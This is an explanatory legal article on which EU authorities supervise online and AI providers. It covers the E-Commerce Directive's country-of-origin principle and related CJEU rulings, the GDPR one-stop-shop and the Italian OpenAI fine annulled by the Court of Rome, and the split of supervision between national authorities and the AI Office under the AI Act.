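# The EU country-of-origin principle and where AI providers are supervised

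## Home-state control under the E-Commerce Directive

The country-of-origin principle is a rule of European Union law on online services. Under it, the member state where a provider is established, called the home state, governs and supervises the service, even if most users live elsewhere in the EU. Any other member state where the provider offers the service, or where people use it, is a host state.

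The country-of-origin principle addresses which member states' laws apply to a company that offers online services across the EU. A company in Ireland can offer a search engine, a shop or a chatbot to people in all 27 member states without opening an office in the other 26. Each state has its own regulators and its own laws on advertising, contracts and harmful content. The company would have to comply with 27 sets of rules if all these laws applied. Applying only Irish law avoids this, but it means that a user in Portugal depends on a regulator in Dublin.

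The European Union's *Directive on electronic commerce* (2000), usually called the E-Commerce Directive, determines which member state supervises most online services. A directive requires each member state to pass national rules that achieve a set result, whereas a regulation applies directly. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes such laws and checks that member states respect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets them, often at the request of a national court, which then decides the dispute in line with that interpretation. Other EU laws divide supervision differently. Under the one-stop-shop in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), one lead authority supervises a company's cross-border data processing, while the AI Act splits supervision between national authorities and the Commission.

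### What Article 3 requires

Article 3(1) of the directive requires each member state to ensure that the online services of providers established on its territory comply with its national law. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, make the home authority responsible for protecting all EU citizens, not only those of its own country. Article 19 adds that member states must have adequate means of supervision and must help one another as quickly as possible. In principle, then, an Irish regulator works on behalf of the Portuguese user, but the directive does not set a minimum budget or staff for that regulator.

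Article 3(2) bars a host state from restricting services from another member state for reasons that fall within the "coordinated field", the area of law that the principle covers. In practice, the host state has to accept a service that complies with the home state's law, even where the host state's own law is stricter. EU lawyers call this mutual recognition.

Home-state control under the directive covers information society services, which are services normally provided for remuneration, at a distance, by electronic means and at the user's individual request. The payment need not come from the user. The recitals include free services, such as search tools, as long as they are part of an economic activity. Video-on-demand qualifies, but broadcast television does not, because viewers do not request it individually. A service ordered through an app does not always qualify. In Principle, the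 newsletter of the law firm Wardyński & Partners, cites a ruling on Uber in France, in which the CJEU classed the company's ride service as transport and so left it outside the directive.

A provider is established where it actually pursues an economic activity from a fixed base for an indefinite period. It is not established in a country merely because its servers are there or people there can open its website. If a provider has several bases, the relevant one is where it provides the service in question from or, if that is hard to determine, where its activities for that service are centred. Subsidiaries of foreign companies count, so American groups can rely on the principle. In Principle notes that Airbnb and Google operate through subsidiaries in Ireland, and Amazon through one in Luxembourg. Under older case law cited in the recitals, a state can act against a provider that settled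 elsewhere to escape its laws while directing all or most of its activity at that state. This will rarely apply to a company that serves the whole EU.

The coordinated field covers national requirements on starting an online service, such as qualifications, permits and notifications, and on running one, such as rules on the provider's behaviour, the content of the service, advertising, contracts and liability. It includes general rules as well as those written specifically for online services, but not requirements for physical goods, their delivery or offline services.

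Article 1(5) excludes taxation, data protection, cartel law, gambling for money and certain work of notaries and courtroom lawyers from the directive. Under the tax exclusion, the CJEU has allowed host states to require Airbnb to hand over rental data and withhold tax. The data protection exclusion probably matters more for AI companies, since a complaint about personal data in a chatbot's training set falls under the GDPR, which has its own rules on which authority is in charge. An annex exempts further fields from Article 3, including copyright, industrial property, obligations in consumer contracts and the permissibility of unsolicited commercial email.

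Providers with no establishment in the EU cannot invoke the principle either. A company that serves Europeans directly from California may face separate rules in each member state, unless some other EU law prevents it.

### When a host state may step in

Article 3(4) allows exceptions to the ban on host-state restrictions, subject to conditions. The host state needs one of four reasons: public policy, public health, public security or the protection of consumers, including investors. Public policy is a broad category that includes the prevention and prosecution of crime, the protection of minors, and the fight against incitement to hatred and violations of human dignity.

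Besides having a good reason, the host state must direct its measure at "a given information society service" that harms the interest in question or presents a serious and grave risk of harming it. The measure must also be proportionate, which means it may not go further than its aim justifies.

The host state must also first ask the home state to act. If the home state does not act or does too little, the host state must notify both the home state and the Commission of its intended measure. These steps do not hold up court proceedings or criminal investigations. In urgent cases, Article 3(5) allows the host state to act first, but it must then notify the measure as soon as possible and explain the urgency. Under Article 3(6), the Commission examines whether the measure is compatible with EU law and, if it is not, asks the host state to drop it. The host state can go ahead without waiting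 for the Commission's view.

### How the Court of Justice has applied the exception

The most contested condition for member states has been that a measure must target a "given" service. In 2023 the CJEU had to decide whether a host state could use the exception to regulate whole categories of companies, as legislatures normally do.

*Google Ireland v KommAustria* (C-376/22) concerned an Austrian law that required communication platforms, domestic and foreign, to set up systems for reporting and checking potentially illegal content and to publish regular reports. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Combating illegal content on the Internet* (2023), fines could reach €10 million. The Austrian regulator, KommAustria, declared that the law applied to Google, Meta and TikTok, which provide their European services from Ireland. The companies went to court and won. The CJEU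 held that a host state may not use the exception to home-state control for "general and abstract" measures that apply to every provider in a category.

Lacourt (2023) sets out the CJEU's reasoning in *CJEU judgment*, a note for the European Audiovisual Observatory. The word "given" refers to an individual service. The procedure also implies an individual service, because a host state can only ask the home state to act if it knows which provider, and therefore which home state, is involved. The CJEU also considered the directive's purpose. If each host state could regulate whole categories of services, providers would again face the differing national laws that the directive was meant to remove.

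Italy tried a different justification, the enforcement of an EU regulation on fairness towards businesses that sell through platforms. In 2020 and 2021 it required online intermediation services and search engines to enter a national register, report on their economic situation and pay a contribution to the communications regulator, AGCOM. Airbnb, Google, Amazon and others objected, and on 30 May 2024 the CJEU agreed with them. The CJEU's press release on these cases, *E-commerce* (2024), gives two grounds. The Italian duties were general and abstract, and they were not necessary to protect any of the interests listed in Article 3(4), even if they were meant to enforce an EU regulation. *In Principle* explains that the duties protected consumers at most indirectly and that the CJEU reads exceptions strictly.

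Expedia was also a claimant, but it had no EU subsidiary, so the CJEU did not apply the country-of-origin principle to it. The CJEU held only that the EU regulation could not justify the Italian measures, which was the point the Italian court had raised.

The Grand Chamber, a larger panel of judges that hears important cases, issued the most recent major ruling on 16 June 2026, in two joined French disputes. In one, WebGroup Czech Republic and NKL Associates, Czech companies that run pornographic websites, challenged French rules on age checks. According to Sousa (2026), in *CJEU*, the French criminal code forbids anyone to make pornography accessible to minors, and the media regulator Arcom can serve a particular site with formal notice to install an age-verification system. In the other, Coyote System, a French company that offers driving assistance, challenged a power to stop such services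 from passing on users' messages about certain roadside police checks.

One dispute was whether criminal law belongs to the coordinated field. The CJEU held that it does where it regulates how a company starts or runs an online service, so a state cannot avoid the principle by moving a rule into its criminal code. According to Baker McKenzie, a law firm that advises online platforms, the defenders of the French rules also argued for an unwritten exception based on human dignity and the rights of the child. The CJEU declined to create one, but it considered those rights when assessing proportionality under the existing exception.

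According to the CJEU's digest of the judgment, France cannot apply its general criminal-law duty to providers established in other member states. The individual notices, however, can qualify as measures against a given service, and they are proportionate if the site has not taken the protective steps that EU audiovisual law requires of video-sharing platforms. Except in urgent cases, France still had to ask the Czech Republic to act and had to notify its intentions before serving the notices. The CJEU left it to the French Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, to check whether these conditions had been met.

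This explains why reports of the judgment seemed to contradict each other. The headline of the CJEU's press release, *Information society services* (2026), announced that member states may require age verification on pornographic websites, while the text confirms that such obligations are in principle a matter for the home state. Both statements are correct, because France may order a named Czech site to check ages once it has followed the procedure, but may not simply apply its general prohibition to all Czech sites.

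How much this leaves to host states is debatable. Baker McKenzie expects that a very large share of national media and digital rules no longer applies to providers from other member states. That reading would benefit the firm's clients, but it follows fairly directly from the case law, at least for rules that impose duties on a whole category of services. The firm also expects member states to redraft their laws to rely on individual orders. France had already begun to do so after the Austrian case. Its authorities told the Commission they would limit certain new provisions to services established in France or outside the EU, and extend them to services in other member states one by one, after the required procedure.

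### A hypothetical age check for chatbots

In a hypothetical case, Portugal passes a law that requires every chatbot provider to verify its users' ages or face a fine. One provider is a company in Dublin that sells subscriptions and also offers a free version.

The chatbot is very likely an information society service, because it answers users' requests at a distance and by electronic means. The free version should qualify too, as part of a business. The company must also be genuinely established in Ireland, with staff and activity there from which it provides the service. If a US parent company with no EU establishment provided the chatbot, the principle would not restrict Portugal.

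The Portuguese rule also falls within the coordinated field, since it regulates how a provider runs its service. The CJEU treated the French age checks the same way. If Portugal had regulated what the company may do with personal data collected during the check, the question would fall under data protection law.

As written, the law cannot bind the Dublin company because it covers every chatbot, which makes it general and abstract. Its aim of protecting children does not change that. Portugal can still apply the law to Portuguese providers and, as far as this directive is concerned, to providers outside the EU.

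The Portuguese regulator would need a legal power to issue individual orders, and evidence about this particular service, to act against the Dublin chatbot. If it found that the chatbot regularly produced sexual content for 13-year-olds, it would ask Ireland to intervene. If Ireland did not respond adequately, the regulator would notify Ireland and the Commission and then order the company to introduce age checks. If the danger were urgent, it could issue the order first and notify them afterwards.

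The company would still have arguments against such an order. In the French case, proportionality rested partly on EU audiovisual law, which names age verification as a suitable measure for the most harmful content on video-sharing platforms. A text chatbot may not be such a platform, so Portugal would probably have to justify the burden another way. The company could also dispute the level of risk. According to Baker McKenzie, a Düsseldorf court accepted in 2023 that pornography posed a serious and grave risk to minors, but was not persuaded that material merely likely to impair their development did. That decision was under appeal and does not bind courts in other countries, but it suggests that an order against a chatbot built for erotic role-play would be easier to defend than one against a general homework assistant. The June 2026 judgment did not address whether the Digital Services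 Act, the EU's regulation on online intermediaries, displaces national child-protection rules for the online platforms it covers.

Portugal would have to repeat this work for each chatbot. *In Principle* reads the case law as allowing a measure against more than one provider if the state can identify all of them, but notes that such a narrowly targeted rule might be challenged as discriminatory.

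### The 2021 dispute over the principle

Member states argued openly about whether to keep this arrangement while they negotiated the Digital Services Act. The Commission's proposal retained home-state supervision. Agence Europe's *EU legislation on digital services, the Netherlands calls for clarification* reported in November 2020, before the proposal appeared, that the Netherlands, France and Austria had called for changes to clarify or improve the country-of-origin principle.

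France then went further and wanted host-state authorities to have their own powers to intervene, particularly against online marketplaces. Buri's *The DSA proposal and France*, written during the negotiations, reports that France pointed to failures in GDPR enforcement and feared the same stalemate under the new law. Germany, Italy and Spain appeared to support France's position. Germany had already warned that monitoring services for the entire internal market might overwhelm the authorities of a single home state, and suggested that other member states or the Commission should be able to step in. Its comments are collected in *Digital Services Act* (2021), a working document of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate EU laws.

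Ireland organised the opposition to weakening the principle in the Digital Services Act. A diplomatic source quoted by Bertuzzi (2021), in *Ireland draws a red line on country of origin principle in DSA*, said that Ireland regarded any erosion of the principle as a red line. Ten other states joined it in a paper, the Council of the EU's *Effective supervision under the Digital Services Act* (2021). They argued that the principle lets a business know which rules it must follow and which authority it must deal with. Because digital services often operate at large scale and on low margins, they argued, the cost of complying with 27 systems would fall hardest on small companies, and only very large ones could expand across the EU. Some smaller platforms agreed. The Irish Times' *Tech firms say EU rules should ensure they are regulated* quotes a joint statement in which Twitter, Vimeo, Automattic,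 the Czech search engine Seznam and the German social network Jodel warned that a weaker principle would entrench the largest players.

Ireland and Luxembourg had an interest in the outcome, since most of the largest platforms had their European bases there, but that does not explain why countries such as Finland, Romania and Slovakia also signed. The argument about small companies is plausible, because a start-up with ten employees cannot follow the legislation of 27 countries. It is weaker for a company the size of Google, which can afford the lawyers. The paper gives no figures of its own on the savings and relies on the Commission's assessment that the principle had significantly reduced compliance costs.

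The objection from host states is harder to dismiss for those large companies. A government that answers to its voters for their children's safety has to rely on a foreign regulator those voters cannot influence. The exception in Article 3(4) lets the government act, but the process is slow if the provider resists. The French age-check case reached the CJEU in 2024, and the court answered more than two years later. But wider powers for host states would be available to every government, and Buri notes the worry that countries with rule-of-law problems could use them to restrict free speech.

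The Irish-led group presented the choice as one between a single home authority and 27 national ones. By late 2021 France was proposing a third option, in which the Commission would have enforcement powers over only the very largest platforms. Luxembourg, which had signed the Irish-led paper, was among the supporters. The Digital Services Act, adopted in October 2022, gave the Commission such powers and left home states to supervise most smaller services.

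## The GDPR one-stop-shop and the OpenAI case

The GDPR's one-stop-shop, which has applied since May 2018, is narrower than the country-of-origin principle, which determines both which country's law applies and which country's regulator enforces it. Because the GDPR is largely the same in every member state, the one-stop-shop only has to determine which authority leads. A company that moves its European headquarters from Berlin to Dublin keeps almost all the same data protection duties but has a different lead regulator.

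### Which authority leads

Article 55 gives each national data protection authority power on its own territory, but Article 56 overrides this for cross-border processing. Processing is cross-border if it takes place in the context of a company's establishments in several member states, or in the context of a single EU establishment but substantially affects people in more than one state. The lead authority is then the one where the company has its main or only EU establishment, and the company deals only with that authority.

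An authority that receives a complaint can therefore forward it to the company's lead authority in another country. In 2024 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb complained to several authorities about Meta's plan to train AI on its users' data. According to noyb's record, Italy's authority, the Garante, forwarded the complaint it had received to Meta's lead authority, the Irish Data Protection Commission, on 31 July 2024.

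A company's main establishment is normally its central administration in the EU. If another of its EU offices decides why and how the company processes data, and has the power to implement those decisions, that office counts instead. This left some doubt about American groups that have a European headquarters but make the important decisions at home. In February 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, concluded in its Opinion 04/2024 that a European headquarters is a main establishment only if it makes the decisions on data processing and has the power to implement them. If managers in San Francisco make them, the company has no main establishment and cannot use the one-stop-shop. The company has to prove where it makes its decisions.

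### What the other authorities can do

The lead authority investigates and, under Article 60, must send a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, such as those in states where the processing substantially affects people. Those authorities have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". If the lead authority does not accept an objection, the EDPB settles the dispute under Article 65, normally by a two-thirds majority, and the lead authority must base its final decision on the EDPB's decision.

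The other authorities have used this power against the Irish authority. They objected to its draft decision on WhatsApp, and the EDPB required a substantially higher fine, according to *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, an article in the marketing trade publication PPC Land. In a dispute over Meta, the Irish authority challenged some of the EDPB's 2022 decisions in court and lost, according to The Brussels Times' *Personal data*. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems welcomed the result but said the case would now return to Ireland and might take years more.

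A lead authority thus has less power than a home state under the E-Commerce Directive, because its peers can outvote it. But they can vote only after it submits a draft decision, so a slow lead authority can delay a case for all of them. The GDPR Procedural Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, is meant to limit such delays and will apply from 2 April 2027. The lead authority will generally have 15 months to submit a draft decision, with an extension of up to 12 months for complex cases. Under a simplified procedure, it will have 12 months. The regulation also harmonises the requirements for an admissible complaint and obliges the lead authority to share its view of the key issues early. It does not change which authority leads. During the legislative negotiations, PPC Land reported criticism that the proposal would create about ten types of procedure and slow enforcement further.

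### When another authority can act by itself

Article 56(2) lets an authority handle a case that concerns only an establishment in its own state, or that substantially affects people only there. It must first tell the lead authority, which can take over the case. Under Article 66, an authority that sees an urgent need to protect people may adopt provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months. It can ask the EDPB for an urgent decision if it wants longer-lasting measures.

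The one-stop-shop does not apply to a company with no EU establishment, even if it has appointed the EU representative that the GDPR generally requires. Each national authority can then act on its own territory. In early 2025, the Italian authority limited the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek (Garante Privacy, 2026). In July 2026, the authority fined Character Technologies, the American company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, €158,000. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, the company's failings included naming its EU representative late.

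Some privacy rules also fall outside the GDPR. The ePrivacy Directive, for example, protects information stored on a person's phone. In November 2026 the Garante fined Meta's Irish company €805 million under the Italian law that implements the Directive, the largest fine in the authority's history according to Panetta, in *The Garante's recent 805M euro sanction on the ePrivacy Directive*. The Facebook app for Android had looked through users' photo galleries to suggest pictures to post, without their specific consent. Meta argued that the Irish authority had jurisdiction. According to Wraight (2026), in *Italy's Garante fines Meta €805m over Facebook access to Android photos*, the Garante replied that the ePrivacy rules contain no one-stop-shop. An AI assistant that reads files on a phone could raise the same issue, so even a provider with a clear lead authority may have to answer to other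 authorities.

### How the Italian case against OpenAI unfolded

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when it had no establishment in the EU. On 20 March 2023 a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante opened an investigation on its own initiative after reading press reports about the bug, as Garante Privacy's *provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) records. On 30 March it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy.

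On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban in return for a list of measures, including an information campaign in the Italian media. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check within weeks.

OpenAI had founded an Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland, on 24 March 2023, four days after the breach and six days before the Italian ban, so the ban cannot have prompted it. The Irish authority did not recognise the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment until 15 February 2024, after the Garante had formally opened proceedings against OpenAI on 26 January.

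The Garante continued with the case. It divided the infringements into those it regarded as finished, which it kept, and what it regarded as still going on, which it sent to Ireland. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. It found that OpenAI had

- failed to notify it of the March 2023 breach,
- not shown that it had identified a legal basis for training its models before it started,
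- given people inadequate information about the use of their data,
- lacked a system to check users' ages, and
- not run the campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023.

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 a single judge of the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the power to issue it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The judge did not examine the other nine grounds, so did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

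### The reasoning of the Court of Rome

The GDPR has no rule for a company that gains its first EU establishment during an investigation. The court therefore relied on the EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019), which the French and Swedish authorities had requested. The opinion is not binding, but the court treated it as an authoritative guide to the regulation.

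In that opinion, the EDPB concluded that competence can move to another authority until a final decision is taken. A company that sets up its first EU establishment during a procedure can benefit from the one-stop-shop, and the authorities must transfer "every pending proceeding" to its new lead authority. The EDPB chose the final decision as the cut-off partly because it is easy to identify. Under this rule, the Garante lawfully opened its OpenAI case in January 2024 but should have handed it to Ireland in February, because it did not take its final decision until November.

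The Garante answered that the opinion covered only ongoing infringements. It cited a paragraph in which the EDPB wrote that the questions put to it "mainly" concern continuing or continuous infringements, meaning a single act that lasts or a series of similar acts. The court held that "mainly" does not mean "only". In its reading, the EDPB was describing the cases where a change of establishment is most likely to matter, and a change can also affect a finished infringement if the procedure is still open.

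This is a convincing reading of one word, but other evidence favours the Garante. In May 2024 the EDPB's task force on ChatGPT published a report on the national investigations. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the task force wrote in a footnote that authorities should transfer pending proceedings about infringements of a "continuing or continuous nature" to the lead authority. It apparently did not write that authorities could keep cases about infringements that had ended, but it had no reason to mention the distinction unless it mattered.

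The court argued more broadly that jurisdiction must not depend on the merits, because a judge has to know whether an authority was competent before examining what the company did. Under the Garante's approach, the judge would first have to decide whether each infringement had ended, which is often debatable and is itself part of the merits. Several authorities could also handle parts of the same case, as happened when the Garante sent only part of its file to Ireland.

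This concern is sensible, but it may prove less than the court thought. Courts often have to look at some facts to establish jurisdiction. Under the GDPR itself, an authority has to know where a company takes its decisions and whom the processing affects to work out which authority leads. It is usually easier to establish when a duty to report a breach expired than either of these, but harder to say when a company stopped training its models without a legal basis.

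The Garante also argued that the applicable rules were those in force when the infringements took place. The court replied that the rules had not changed, but that OpenAI now had an establishment in the EU, and the EDPB had explained the consequences of such a change. Other authorities that had opened cases against OpenAI had passed their files to Ireland after 15 February 2024, and the court took this as confirmation.

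Finally, the court considered the situations in which an authority other than the lead can act, including when the lead declines to handle a case. It found that none applied but gave little explanation. The reasons are fairly clear for two of these situations. ChatGPT affected people well beyond Italy, which rules out Article 56(2), and a €15 million fine is not a provisional measure under Article 66.

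The court classified OpenAI Ireland as the company's single EU establishment and relied on the Irish recognition for the date. It did not examine whether OpenAI took its decisions on data in Dublin or in San Francisco. The EDPB's 2024 opinion makes that decisive for a main establishment, but Article 56 lists single establishments separately, and it is less clear how far the same test applies to them.

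### Can Ireland punish what happened before?

Christakis and Monga (2026) argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the court explained why the Garante lost its power over OpenAI's conduct, but not how the Irish authority could have gained it. They argue that a lead authority's competence comes from the establishment, and OpenAI had no establishment in Ireland until after the conduct ended. If they are right, no authority in the EU may be able to punish that conduct.

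The unreported breach is the clearest example. Companies normally have 72 hours to report a breach after learning of it, and PPC Land points out that this period had expired before OpenAI founded its Irish subsidiary.

Christakis and Monga illustrate the stakes with a hypothetical about DeepSeek. The company has no EU establishment and therefore no lead authority, so about a dozen European authorities are investigating it in parallel. If it opened an establishment and obtained recognition a month before one of these authorities issued a fine, that fine would be invalid under the Court of Rome's reasoning, as would any fine from the other pending cases. Yet the new lead authority might have no power over conduct that had already ended in other member states.

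On the alternative reading, the whole file passes to the new lead authority, which in OpenAI's case is the Irish authority. The EDPB wrote that a transferred proceeding "will continue" there in cooperation with the other authorities, and it set no limit on how far back the new authority may look. It also noted that a new lead authority can use evidence gathered by the previous one, and that its solution reduces the risk that no authority considers itself in charge. On this view, the Garante would have lost control of the OpenAI case but could still have objected to an Irish draft decision. Ireland would not be imposing new duties retroactively if the GDPR already bound OpenAI at launch, but OpenAI disputed that it did and the court left the question open.

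This is the more natural reading of the opinion, but the opinion cannot give Ireland a power that the GDPR does not. The definition of cross-border processing poses a difficulty because it requires processing "in the context of the activities" of an establishment in the EU. OpenAI's processing does not seem to have met that definition before the company had an establishment there, even though it affected people across Europe.

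However, some authority should be competent whether or not Article 56 covers this earlier conduct. If it does, Ireland can act, and if it does not, the general rule in Article 55 should still apply and the Garante should have kept its case. Christakis and Monga fear a gap, which would open if courts in different countries disagreed, for instance if an Irish court held that Ireland had no power over the same conduct that the Court of Rome had removed from Italy's jurisdiction. They suggest that the question may need to go to the CJEU, whose answer would bind both courts.

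In the DeepSeek scenario, the company would also have to prove that its new establishment was real and lasting, as the EDPB requires, and final decisions taken before the change would stand. These safeguards would stop a letterbox company, but probably not a genuine subsidiary opened partly to move a dozen investigations to one authority. Even if the new lead authority had full power over past conduct, the company might gain years while that authority worked through the files.

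### What has happened since the judgment

The Garante could have appealed to Italy's supreme court, the Corte di Cassazione. In March 2026 it was waiting for the written reasons for the annulment before deciding. In late November 2026, the annulment was still the last entry in Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the case, *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*. This suggests that there was no appeal, though one may have gone unreported. Judges elsewhere in the EU do not have to follow the ruling.

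Ireland's Data Protection Commission does not appear to have announced any decision on ChatGPT's launch, or said publicly what it has done with the files it received. Its recent public work on AI has mostly concerned new products. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which staff try to influence products before they reach the European market.

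Several large technology companies had planned to train AI models on private messages that their AI agents or similar tools could access. On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission announced that this kind of engagement had led them to promise not to do so (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools*, 2026). The authority did not name the companies, so it is unclear whether OpenAI was among them.

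## Who supervises AI providers under the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has neither a home-state rule nor a lead authority. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. Which authority supervises a provider depends mainly on what the provider supplies and who made the underlying model.

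A general-purpose AI model can perform many distinct tasks and be built into many systems. An AI system is the product that people use, such as a chatbot. A provider develops a system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer, such as a hospital that buys a chatbot for its staff, uses a system under its own authority for purposes that aren't personal.

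National market surveillance authorities, which check products on their own state's market, supervise most AI systems. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models. Its AI Office is also the sole supervisor of certain AI systems, mostly those from companies that make their own models.

### National authorities and their own markets

For most AI systems, the Act follows EU product safety law. Under that law, a Spanish inspector can have a dangerous toy removed from Spanish shops no matter where its manufacturer is based. Article 70 requires each member state to designate at least one market surveillance authority. Article 74 applies Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general EU law on product checks, which lets these authorities demand documents, inspect premises and order withdrawals.

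Suppose an Estonian company sells an app that turns photos of real people into fake nudes without their consent, and it built the app on another company's model. The AI Act has prohibited such apps since 2 December 2026. Under Article 79, the Spanish authority can evaluate the app if it has sufficient reason to think the app endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the app breaks the Act, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does not comply, Spain can ban the app from its market, and must then notify the Commission and the other member states.

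The Commission and the other states normally have three months to object, but only 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified and the other states must restrict the app too. If Estonia objects, Article 81 requires the Commission to consult Spain and the company, then decide whether the ban is justified. The Commission has six months from Spain's notification to decide, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. If it agrees with Spain, all member states must restrict the app; otherwise, Spain must lift the ban.

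Spain can act without first asking Estonia to do so, which the E-Commerce Directive would require, and an objection from Estonia carries no more weight than one from any other member state. The home state still matters in practice, because the company's staff and files are there. If the Spanish authority needs documents or enforcement in Estonia, it can ask its Estonian counterpart, which must normally help but can refuse, for instance if the request would substantially impair its own work.

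### General-purpose AI models

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties of model providers, and the AI Office carries out the enforcement. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

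These duties took effect in August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could engage with providers only informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before the duties took effect generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

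A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, but the member state where the representative is based does not gain power over the model. "A US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach," the lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A national authority that suspects a model provider of breaking the rules can ask the Commission to act.

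### AI systems reserved for the AI Office

The original AI Act already gave the AI Office powers over systems whose provider had also made the model. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced Article 75(1) and gave the Office exclusive competence over AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or from another company in the same undertaking (broadly, the same corporate group). This competence also covers systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission designates these services under the Digital Services Act if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

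Four kinds of system stay with national authorities even if the same provider made the model:

- systems related to products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and toys,
- safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply,
- certain systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions, and
- systems used in the administration of justice.

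The recitals explain that some sectors already have specialised supervisors. These exceptions do not apply to systems inside very large platforms or search engines.

Under Article 56 of the Digital Services Act, by contrast, a provider's home state, where it has its main establishment, has exclusive power to supervise smaller services. Only the Commission can enforce the additional duties of very large platforms and search engines. It can also enforce their general duties, which the home state may enforce only if the Commission has not opened proceedings over the same infringement.

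Unlike the Digital Services Act, the AI Act sets no size threshold for systems built on a provider's own model. The AI Office therefore supervises even a ten-person company that trains a general-purpose model and sells a chatbot built on it. If a company builds its chatbot on someone else's model, national authorities supervise it in every state where it offers the chatbot, even if the company is a multinational, unless the chatbot is part of a very large platform or search engine.

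### The AI Office's powers and the home state's role

Article 75a gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over these systems. The Office can request information, order a company to give access to its AI system and explain it, and require it to keep relevant data. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge can check whether the inspection is arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the investigation is necessary.

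The AI Office can close a case by making a company's commitments binding. Otherwise, it must send the company preliminary findings before it can establish an infringement. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) links fines to the scale in Article 99. For large companies, the maximum fine is the higher of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, and the higher of €15 million or 3% for most other infringements. Companies that ignore certain orders also face daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover.

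The AI Office has five years from the end of an infringement to use these powers. Under draft rules described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), each of six investigative steps would restart that period, with a maximum of ten years.

The provider's home state has a supporting role and, unlike a lead authority under the GDPR, does not draft the decision. The AI Office sends it copies of information requests, notifies it before an inspection and passes on reports of serious incidents. The home state's authorities must assist when needed and can investigate on the AI Office's behalf. If the provider has only a representative in the EU, the representative's state receives the copies and notices.

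Under Article 75(2a), any national authority with well-founded reasons to suspect an infringement can ask the AI Office to act. The authority must name the company, set out the facts and identify the provisions at issue. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it intends to use its powers and, if not, why. It must take "utmost account" of the request, but it does not have to open a case, and the article gives the national authority no power to act in its place. Individuals can complain to the AI Office directly, so a Portuguese user does not have to go through a regulator in Dublin.

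### Five examples

| Case | Supervisor under the AI Act | Role of the provider's home state |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own chatbot, built on its own model | AI Office, for both model and chatbot | Receives copies and notices about the chatbot, and assists |
| The same chatbot used by a hospital | AI Office for the developer; the hospital's national authority for the hospital's duties as deployer | Same as above for the developer |
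| A hiring tool built by an Irish start-up on another firm's model | National authorities, each on its own market; AI Office for the model | Ireland supervises its own market and helps other authorities |
| A chatbot from a developer with no EU establishment | AI Office if the developer also made the model; otherwise national authorities, each on its own market | None; if the AI Office is in charge, any representative's state receives the copies and notices |
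| Grok inside X | AI Office | Ireland receives copies and notices, and assists |

How a hospital uses a general chatbot could change which authority supervises the system. If the hospital used it to decide which emergency patients to treat first, the chatbot would become a high-risk system and the hospital would become its provider under Article 25. A national authority would then take over supervision, because the model and the new system would come from different undertakings. If the chatbot's developer sold a version as a medical device, that version would also fall under national supervision, through the exception for regulated products.

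A French authority could investigate the hiring tool's sales in France without waiting for Ireland. If it could not finish the investigation because it lacked information about the underlying model, it could ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to provide the information it considers relevant.

The AI Office supervises Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because the same undertaking makes the model and the chatbot, and because X is a designated very large online platform. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission supervises X's additional duties and shares the power to enforce its general duties with the Irish media regulator. Under the GDPR, the Irish Data Protection Commission is the lead authority because X has its European headquarters in Dublin.

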